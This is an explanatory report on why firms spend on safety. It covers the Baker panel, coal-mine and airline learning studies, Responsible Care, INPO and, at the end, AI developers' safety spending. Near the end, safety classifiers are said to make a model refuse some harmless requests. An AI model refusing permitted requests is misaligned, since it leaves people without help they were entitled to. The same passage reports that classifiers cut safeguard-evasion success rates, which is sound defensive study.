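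Almost all the evidence for drift comes from case studies. The Baker panel found that staff at all five of BP's American refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. It also found that some staff worked a lot of overtime and that head office had overloaded the refineries with well-intentioned initiatives, which fits Rasmussen's point about workload.

In 2004, Statoil lost control of a well on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A, which it ran, during work to reuse the well's slot. Gas from the blowout surrounded the platform but did not catch fire. Most of the crew left by helicopter while others stayed to regain control. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture that had subjected safety-critical work to the pursuit of better business performance, and credit the crew's ingenuity for preventing a disaster.

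These studies start with accidents and trace their causes, so they can't show how often firms cut costs without becoming dangerous. Some cuts are also sensible, especially at a firm that was spending too much. Statistical studies do link pressure to meet profit forecasts with higher injury rates, but they don't cover disasters.

### Using injury rates to judge the risk of disaster

When managers can't observe the risk of disaster, they may rely on something they can count, as BP's managers did with injury rates before the Texas City explosion.

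Suppose injuries at the refinery fall by half because workers wear better boots and drive more slowly. If managers conclude that the chance of an explosion has also halved, they will cut safety spending from $13.9 million to $6.9 million, which will double the true chance of an explosion.

The Baker panel, which criticised BP for this mistake, based its findings on visits, interviews, technical reviews and a survey of workers at five refineries. It examined no other company, so it could not say how common the mistake is, though it was sure that other companies had similar weaknesses.

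The oil industry later adopted a voluntary set of process safety indicators with four tiers. The first tiers count incidents that caused harm or released material, and the later ones track early signs of trouble. The CSB welcomed the system but noted that only the first two tiers are standardised as rates per hour worked. Companies can therefore compare their past incidents with those of other companies, but not the early signs that might let them prevent future incidents.

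### Are some accidents unavoidable?

These mechanisms all suggest that firms could prevent more disasters by judging risk better. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some industries this would not be enough. In systems such as nuclear plants, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and the parts are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices can make this worse by making the system more complicated. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

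If Perrow is right, no amount of spending can bring the chance of disaster below some minimum. Suppose that minimum is 0.2 percent a year for the refinery. The best level of spending falls only slightly, from $13.9 million to $12.8 million, but the unavoidable risk costs society $4 million a year on average. At a plant where a disaster would do $200 billion of harm, the same minimum would cost $400 million a year, probably more than the plant earns. Perrow's argument therefore matters most for deciding whether to run such a plant.

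Another group, at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and found constant training, several people checking the same task, and a willingness to let the person with the most expertise take charge in an emergency. The Baker panel took a similar view, and its report begins, "Process safety accidents can be prevented."

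One of the panel's members, Frank Bowman, had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which was responsible for more than 100 reactors. The panel's report calls the programme's safety record exemplary and says its ships have travelled over 128 million miles since 1953. But even a perfect record would be consistent with Perrow's argument. If 100 reactors ran for 50 years without an accident, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly chance of one was below about 1 in 1,700 per reactor. At that rate, an industry of 400 plants would have a disaster about every four years.

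The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Perrow accepted that such accidents would be rare, and the Berkeley group did not show that any organisation had removed the risk completely. Both rely mainly on case studies. Perrow chose cases because something went wrong, while the Berkeley group chose theirs because little did. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more close calls than the Berkeley group's optimistic theory would suggest.

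Thinkers50's *Management In The Age Of Meltdowns*, by an author of the book *Meltdown*, argues that nobody can predict every path to catastrophe in a complex system. But smaller failures and near misses often come first, so a firm that tracks them can prevent some disasters. This advice is sensible, though plants that never have a disaster also have small failures, so managers must decide which ones justify an expensive response.

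It is also unclear how well the navy's methods would work in a company. The navy doesn't have to earn a profit from its reactors, so it can afford training and duplicate checks that a refinery's owners might see as waste. Airlines and companies that run commercial reactors are more like refineries, but strict regulators oversee both, and nobody has shown how many of their good safety practices they would keep without that supervision.

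## Do firms learn from their own accidents and those of rivals?

Firms often become safer for a few years after a serious accident, their own or a neighbour's, but the improvement fades. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because accident rates tend to fall after a bad year even when nobody has learned anything. Lessons seem to pass between firms mainly when an outside body investigates accidents and presses firms to act on the findings.

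### How researchers measure learning

Researchers can't observe what a firm has learned, so they test whether its past accidents predict a lower accident rate later. A typical analysis estimates

accident rate = a + b × (own past accidents) + c × (rivals' past accidents) + d × (operating experience) + error

for each firm in each year. Operating experience might be the number of miles a railroad has run. If b is negative, firms with more past accidents go on to have fewer than otherwise similar firms, which researchers interpret as learning. A negative c suggests that firms learn from their rivals.

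Chance can also make b negative, because accidents usually return to their normal level after an unlucky year, as injuries did at the inspected warehouse in the earlier example. If accidents were as rare before the bad year as after it, the firm may have learned nothing, so careful researchers check both periods.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) describes a further problem with counting every past success and failure. Suppose a researcher groups a company's rocket launches by the number of failures that came before each one. Nearly every group is then a run of successes ending in one failure, because a failure moves the next launch into a new group. In each of these groups, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest. Successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and failures appear to make it less likely, even if every outcome was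 random.

Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure and no learning. The usual method of measuring learning from failure estimated that each failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, more than the entire 1 percent risk. Over 1,000 repetitions of the simulation, the method almost always found a significant effect. Applied to American liver transplants, it suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only half as large as in random data. A test that avoided the problem found no sign of learning.

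Several of the best-known studies of learning from accidents use similar methods. Bennett and Snyder say their results don't necessarily refute these studies, since each differs in its details, but that readers should be cautious.

### Coal mines after a death

The largest reported effect comes from American coal mines. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that mines learn from their own disasters and from those of others. According to BYU, Madsen's university, the sample contained 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines. BYU reports that after a fatal accident, a mine was about 85 percent less likely to have another over the next two years, but the effect disappeared after about five. It also reports that a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7 percent for a year, and that a fatal accident made one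 at any other American mine 2.5 to 3 percent less likely.

The 85 percent figure probably depends on very few accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. If these mines were average, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another within two years, and an 85 percent fall would leave about one. The real numbers were probably higher, because large mines have more accidents, but they were still small.

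The effect on other mines is smaller in percentage terms but would save far more lives. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 percent fall prevents about one a year, while an 85 percent fall at one average mine prevents about one every 300 years. However, if each of the 39 accidents cut the risk everywhere by 2.5 percent, together they would cut it by more than 60 percent. That seems too much, so the estimate may partly reflect other improvements in mining.

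Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found less learning. They followed American underground mines from 2000 to 2014. In the year after a death, inspectors visited the mine 31 percent more often, and in the second year the mine had 14 percent fewer minor accidents per hour worked. Minor accidents had not been unusually rare before the death, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But deaths and severe accidents did not fall significantly. Deaths were so rare, at 0.3 per million hours worked, that the study could easily have missed a real fall. Still, the result makes Madsen's 85 percent figure harder to accept.

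### What extra safety costs after a disaster

Gowrisankaran and colleagues also studied disasters, which they defined as accidents that killed at least five people. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had 18 percent fewer minor accidents and 80 percent fewer deaths per hour worked, and they produced 11 percent less coal per hour. Safety spending includes the output a firm gives up, so this fall in output is the closest measure of it in this literature. The researchers also compared the cost and benefit per hour worked.

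1. To produce as much coal as before, a mine would need about 12 percent more hours of work. At $40 an hour, this costs $4.84.
2. The fall in deaths is worth $1.69, if preventing one death is worth $6.5 million.
3. The fall in minor accidents is worth $0.24, at $30,000 each.
4. The benefit is therefore $1.93, and the cost is 2.5 times as high.

With the NRC's value of $9.0 million per life, the cost would still be about 1.9 times the benefit. The researchers left out the five mines that had disasters, so their figures miss the value of preventing another one. But those disasters killed fewer than 70 people in total, and preventing all five would have been worth only about 40 cents per hour worked. The benefit was probably even smaller than estimated, because the 80 percent fall in deaths is probably an overestimate. Deaths were also unusually low in some of the quarters before a disaster,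 and the researchers advise caution about the 80 percent figure.

Part of the extra cost seems to have gone to supervision. A separate survey of workers showed about 280 more coal-mining managers in a state two years after a disaster, a rise of more than 40 percent. That figure comes from only four disasters and includes managers at the mines where they happened.

It isn't clear that the managers of these mines learned anything. They may have learned from a disaster that explosions are more likely than they thought, which corrects their estimate of p in the first section's model. They may also have come to expect harsher punishment for the next accident, which raises L. Inspectors did not visit the neighbouring mines more often or fine them more, so stricter enforcement doesn't explain the change. But public anger was strongest near the disaster, and managers may have feared that a court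 would call any later accident negligent. The effect was similar for mines within 200 kilometres of a disaster and weaker for those within 400. A lesson about how mines explode should have been just as useful further away, so fear of punishment probably played a part.

### Which accidents teach the most

An airline that keeps having the same kind of accident might be expected to learn fastest, because the problem is obvious. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, found the opposite. They studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and scored how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. The score for a set of accidents is

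−Σ P × ln P,

where P is the share of causes of each type. If every accident had the same cause, the score is 0. If four causes were equally common, it is 1.39.

Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents the next year. The average was about 4 per 100,000 departures. A typical difference in how varied the causes were within each accident was associated with 0.9 fewer per 100,000 departures, and a typical difference across all of an airline's accidents was associated with 1.7 fewer.

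One executive told researchers how two different accidents led an airline to find a shared cause. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, which caused an accident. Within a year, mechanics at the same airline forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents had nothing obvious in common, the airline investigated further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry. If the accidents had been similar, it might simply have blamed the pilots.

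An airline with many accidents will have more varied causes, so some of this effect could be the fall in accidents that follows any bad run by chance. Haunschild and Sullivan adjusted for the number of past accidents, and their three-year window avoids the worst of the problem with running totals. More reassuringly, varied causes were followed by fewer mistakes by pilots, ground crews, flight attendants and mechanics, but not by air traffic controllers or passengers, whom airlines don't train. A chance fall should have reduced mistakes by all these groups.

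Large airlines didn't benefit from variety in their own accidents. Unlike airlines that flew only a few types of plane, they improved as the whole industry gained experience. They may have better access to information about other airlines' accidents and may employ staff to study it. The FAA may also put more pressure on them.

Firms could learn more from less serious events because there are more of them. From 1986 to 1996, the nine largest airlines each averaged 3 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year. But Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that airlines learn only from near misses of a kind they already recognise as dangerous, so they are most likely to ignore the events that could reveal new dangers.

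Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. This is plausible, since a failed launch, unlike most successful ones, leads to an investigation. But the study relates each launch's outcome to running totals of past successes and failures, a method that finds learning from failure even in random data. The study is therefore weak evidence unless its other adjustments removed the problem.

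### Learning from other firms

Freight railroads provide the most detailed evidence on learning from rivals. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it would regard as normal. Railroads close to that level learned mostly from their own experience, while those far from it learned less from their own experience and more from that of other railroads. A firm whose accident rate is about what it expected may see no reason to look elsewhere for ideas.

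In *My Accident or Yours?*, a later study of the same industry and years, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. The lessons spread through new regulations and the recommendations that outside agencies made after investigating accidents, rather than directly from one railroad to another. Dahlin and Baum conclude that firms can't be left to learn from failures alone.

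This agrees with evidence from coal mining, where, according to BYU, the effect of a fatal accident on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of new regulation. If so, some of the apparent learning in these studies is compliance with rules, and firms might not have made the same changes voluntarily.

A firm can also fail to learn from another firm that uses the same equipment. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made them.

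### Forgetting

Madsen was surprised that a mine was as dangerous four or five years after a fatal accident as it had been before. One possible reason is staff turnover, which was 37 percent a year in mining. If workers left at that rate regardless of how long they had worked there, only 40 percent of those present at an accident would remain after two years and 10 percent after five. But miners who move to another mine remember the accident, so turnover could also spread the lesson.

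A firm can also shift its priorities away from safety while its staff still remember an accident. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied drug makers and argued that serious errors make them focus on safety for a while before they turn back to innovation. New drugs bring in money, whereas the benefit of preventing an error is invisible. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, except that an error temporarily reverses it.

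It can make economic sense for firms to relax their precautions somewhat after an accident. Mines near a disaster, for example, paid about $4.84 for every $1.93 of safety they gained. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no lasting effect on accidents but weak signs that productivity stayed lower. The worst outcome would be for mines to remain less productive because of their new procedures after the safety benefits had gone.

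### What helps lessons spread

Employees report mistakes more readily if they won't be punished for them. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but admitted that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. These were guesses in conversation, but they help explain why so many failures go unreported.

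American aviation tries to solve this problem with confidential reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of errors and hazards from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and it removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives up some deterrence in exchange for information. Madsen recommends a similar trade in mining, with investigators concentrating more on what happened and less on whom to punish.

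Airlines also pool data from ordinary flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning from All Operations* (2022) describes three such programmes, one in the United States, one in Europe and one run by the International Air Transport Association. If a dangerous fault appears once in 10 million flights, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would see it about once in 50 years, but a pool covering 10 million flights a year would record it about once a year. Someone at each airline still has to study the results, which is harder for small airlines.

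Public investigations reach firms that share nothing voluntarily. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and major rail accidents but doesn't regulate either industry, so it is free to criticise their regulators. By law, nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to resist its conclusions than they would if the reports could help a plaintiff.

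The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations, and those for railroads have often stalled. In 1980 a train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in Muldraugh, Kentucky, partly because of badly worn rail, according to Carrier Management (2026). The gas caught fire and about 6,500 people had to leave their homes. The board has since repeatedly recommended rules on when railroads must replace track, but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has not set them. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) report that the FRA had 102 open recommendations from the board, some dating from 1998. The agency said it was acting or planning to act on more than 70 percent of them, and that most of the others were infeasible or already covered by existing rules.

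Shared standards work better when somebody can enforce them, as INPO and the regulator do for American reactors. In Britain, firms that run major chemical sites have had to review past accidents when they identify what could go wrong at their own plant, and include the result in a safety report for the regulator. An operator that disregards a rival's explosion has to explain why its own plant is different.

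## Why do some firms do more than the law requires?

Firms that do more than the law requires, which economists call over-compliance, usually face someone who could penalise them for doing less, such as a regulator, an insurer or an angry community. Most of the evidence concerns pollution, and the few studies of accidents have conflicting findings.

A firm can do more than the law requires and still spend too little on safety. If the law required the imaginary refinery to spend $3 million a year on safety and it spent $6.9 million, it would still be spending only about half of the $13.9 million that is best for society.

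| Explanation | Why the firm does more | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A margin against accidental breaches | Emissions vary, so a firm that aims exactly at the limit will often exceed it | Larger margins where emissions vary more or fines are more likely |
| Heading off stricter rules | Voluntary action may persuade the public not to demand a law | More action when the threat of a law grows, and less when it fades |
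| Raising rivals' costs | A firm that can meet a strict standard cheaply gains if its competitors have to meet it too | Support for stricter rules from the firms that already exceed them |
| Pressure from neighbours and customers | Protests, lawsuits and lost sales cost money | More action at conspicuous plants and firms with well-known brands |
| Managers' convictions | Some managers think it is right | Differences between similar firms under the same pressures |

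A firm can have several of these motives at once. Trade associations tend to oppose stricter rules, so they rarely act as if they want to raise rivals' costs, but an individual member might still gain from such rules.

### Paper mills and other mills' fines

Suppose a paper mill is allowed to discharge up to 100 tonnes of a pollutant a month, and its discharges vary around its target with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. The mill will exceed the limit in half of all months if it aims for 100 tonnes, but in only about 2 percent of months if it aims for 60.

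The mill's best target depends on the expected fine for a violation. Let z be the target, P the chance that the regulator fines a violation, and F(z) the average monthly fine if the regulator fined every violation. The mill should keep cutting until removing another tonne costs as much as it saves in expected fines, P × F′(z). If removing a tonne costs $100 and the expected fine per violation is $37,000, the best target is 60 tonnes. If the mill's managers see the regulator fine another mill and conclude that fines are now twice as likely, the best target falls to 54 tonnes, even though their mill was already well within its limit.

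*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) covers 251 American pulp and paper mills from 1990 to 2004. The average mill discharged less than 40 percent of the oxygen-depleting waste its permit allowed, and about 30 percent of the suspended solids. In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their oxygen-depleting waste by about 6 percent and their solids by about 8 percent. Mills closer to their limits generally cut more, but those far below them cut too.

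State regulators issued only 39 of these fines, averaging $32,700, so the total over the whole period was less than $1.3 million. Mills probably reacted to what they learned from a fine about the regulator, which could impose much heavier penalties.

Mills at greater risk of an accidental breach cut their oxygen-depleting waste more after a fine, which fits the idea of a safety margin. The pattern for solids doesn't fit, but the same treatment removes both pollutants, so the cut in solids may have been partly a side effect. When Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines to mills at random in their data, the effect disappeared. The mills reported their own discharges, but false reports can lead to prison, and the figures were no different when inspectors took samples.

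The study explains why the margin grows after a fine, but not why the average mill stays so far below its limit. Mills may have bought more treatment equipment than they needed because they expected tighter limits later. Earlier research by McClelland and Horowitz rejected the simplest explanation, that cutting pollution further costs the mills almost nothing.

### The social licence

Managers often say that they need the approval of the people around them. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) compared 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On average, the mills discharged 37 percent of the water pollution that their permits allowed. They all used the same production technology, so technical differences were less likely to explain why some were cleaner than others.

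After about 70 interviews, Gunningham and colleagues concluded that a mill needs three "licences". The legal licence is its permits, the economic licence is the approval of investors and customers, and the social licence is acceptance by the community. Managers at one mill said they feared a bad reputation more than the legal penalties for breaking a rule. The licences reinforce one another, because community groups can sue a mill or press regulators for a tighter permit. But economic pressure discourages extra spending, since managers have to compete for funds in an industry that is only sometimes profitable.

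The evidence that social pressure caused the extra effort is weak. Gunningham and colleagues couldn't measure how much pressure each mill faced, so they relied on what managers told them. They also chose three of the mills for their good reputations. The average of 37 percent is close to the national figures for American mills, many of which had no special reputation.

Social pressure seems to be weaker on firms that attract less attention. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that this pressure was generally weak and that ordinary regulation was still essential. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham found in *Motivating Management* that managers in electroplating and chemicals responded mainly to the overall effect of years of inspection and enforcement. Even a conspicuous plant may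 face little pressure to prevent a disaster, because neighbours can notice the smell of a pulp mill but not the corrosion in a refinery's pipes.

The influence of managers' convictions is harder still to test. If it were the main influence, a company should be about equally safe wherever it operates. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reports that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore oil workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The work may have differed between the two regions, and most of these deaths were unrelated to blowouts. Still, a gap that large suggests that a company's values matter less than the rules and customs of the place where it operates.

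### Heading off a stricter law

Firms may also act voluntarily to make a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which the public has to pay to organise a political campaign.

Suppose a law would cut pollution by 50 units, each worth $1 million to the public, and campaigning for the law would cost $20 million. If firms do nothing, the public gains a net $30 million by campaigning. If firms voluntarily cut pollution by 30 units, the law would add only $20 million of benefits, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public still gains $30 million, and firms avoid paying to cut the other 20 units.

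The size of the voluntary cut depends on how much a campaign would cost. At $40 million, a cut of 10 units would be enough to prevent the campaign. Above $50 million, firms would have no reason to cut anything.

Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose. They took rising membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. But conservation groups also protest and sue, so firms' need for a social licence could explain the result about as well.

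The model assumes that the public knows how much a voluntary programme achieves. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which even fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Firms could therefore avoid a law by promising much less than the law would have achieved.

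Coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, is a possible example. After political opposition blocked rules on it, utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing the ash. The US Environmental Protection Agency then stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Nobody can be sure the rules would have prevented the failure.

### Responsible Care

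Responsible Care, the chemical industry's main voluntary programme, started in Canada in 1985, after the gas leak at Bhopal. The American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most Americans didn't distinguish one company from another. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Firms therefore had a reason to support the programme whether or not it prevented accidents.

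Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

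King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used reports of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the releases by how dangerous the chemicals were, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Firms that joined polluted more than similar firms, and afterwards they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, members and non-members improved at about the same rate, so they are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

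A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that plants owned by members of an industry self-regulation program released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

The same two researchers reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

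*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. Firms with more dangerous plants may be more likely to join, so the researchers needed something that affected membership but not accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that air pollution law already required it to reduce. Firms with a large share gave up little by joining, because they had to cut this pollution anyway.

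This method works only if complying with air pollution law doesn't itself make a plant safer. The researchers argue that firms usually comply by treating gases before they leave the plant, which does nothing to prevent explosions. But some firms may have complied by redesigning their processes, which could affect both pollution and the risk of explosions.

The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. It implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants of non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. That is a more plausible fall of about 30 percent, but matching can't allow for differences that the researchers didn't observe. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant.

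The conflicting results on pollution and accidents could both be right. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents often takes only more attention from managers and saves a firm money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and a firm gains little from it when the law doesn't restrict the chemical. If so, a programme without penalties would work only for improvements that are already profitable.

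In 2005 the association began requiring outside auditors to certify its members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it offers no evidence that outside audits were all the programme lacked.

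### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry's programme is much stricter. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to police itself as well as obey tougher rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Many utility executives had treated a reactor like any other power station and paid attention only to its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

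Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known account of what changed. The utilities realised that an accident at any reactor could ruin them all, hence the title. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which an industry's members hold one another to shared standards.

The oil spill commission described how this worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

1. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. Some are INPO's own staff, and the rest are on loan from other utilities.
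2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site watching how people work, and then writes its report.
3. INPO gives the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. About 40 percent of sites get a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year, INPO's president reads every site's grade aloud to the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
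5. The utility then has to correct the problems, and other utilities often lend it experts.

The utilities pay for all this themselves. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. Direct figures like this are rare for safety spending that no regulation requires.

Besides embarrassment, nuclear utilities with poor grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) faced financial and regulatory penalties. The utilities' mutual insurer, which expects them to belong to INPO, charges lower premiums to sites with good grades. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, as it did in the case where a utility's top executives lost their jobs. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Reactor owners also share the cost of one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act.

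| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical firms | 26 utilities |
| Who checks a firm | The firm itself | INPO staff and experts from other utilities |
| Who sees the result | The trade association | All the chief executives, and the insurer |
| Penalty for a poor result | Informal pressure | Higher premiums, and a report to the regulator if the problems are serious |

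The nuclear industry's record improved after 1979. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the typical reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and workers' radiation doses fell to a sixth of their earlier level. It is unclear how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined and the NRC tightened its rules at the same time. INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they predict accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an organisation that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

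### When voluntary spending lasts

A firm is more likely to keep up voluntary spending when it receives the benefit itself. The 1989 grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez cost Exxon more than $3 billion, and in 1992 the company introduced a new system for managing risks. In 2010 its chief executive told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the system was still part of everyday work. Oil companies also promised to pay for research into cleaning up spills, which would have helped every company whether it contributed or not. The commission found that the companies soon forgot those commitments, and when BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, neither the industry nor the government was ready.

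The commission wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, but it expected difficulties. There are many more oil companies than reactor owners, their equipment and drilling sites vary more, and they don't want competitors' inspectors to see their technology. The commission also didn't trust the industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, to run such a body. The institute lobbied against safety rules, and an industry representative said its standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet.

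Oil companies, however, need the government's permission to drill offshore. The commission pointed out that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of that permission. A company that ignored the inspectors could then lose its access to the oil, a far heavier penalty than any Responsible Care could impose.

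## Which of these pressures would raise spending by AI developers?

Regular inspection by outsiders who can stop a model's release is the pressure most likely to raise AI developers' spending on safety. Liability would probably also help where victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay for it. Insurance, reputation and voluntary promises look weaker for now. These conclusions are inferred from other industries, because no one has yet measured well how outside pressure changes what AI developers spend.

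### What an AI developer spends on safety

An AI developer's safety spending includes the pay of staff who test models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them behave as intended. Much of the rest is compute, the processing time on specialised chips used to train and run models. Developers use it to run safety experiments, monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and run classifiers that screen requests for misuse. They also give up output when they delay a model's release or make it refuse requests.

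Classifiers are one source of these costs. In an early evaluation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). They also required noticeably more compute and led the model to refuse some harmless requests.

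The best public figure on the size of safety spending also comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers only one week and uses Anthropic's own definition of safety work. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

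A developer's reported share of safety spending depends on what counts as safety and which total it is compared with. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their hypothetical example, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute on research into more capable models, 4 percent on other research such as safety, and 4 percent on classifiers. If all of the other research counts as safety, safety research is about 6 percent of research compute, while safety research and classifiers together are 8 percent of all compute.

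Outsiders have tried other measures. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured safety's share of the companies' published research, but its author warned that the connection between this share and what the companies do is doubtful.

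Compute is easier to count than refinery maintenance, so researchers could eventually measure AI developers' safety spending more directly than that of any industry covered so far. But developers would have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product.

### Rules and audits

By December 2026, American rules for the largest developers mostly required them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Stronger rules were still proposals.

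| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
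| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, accept outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harm |

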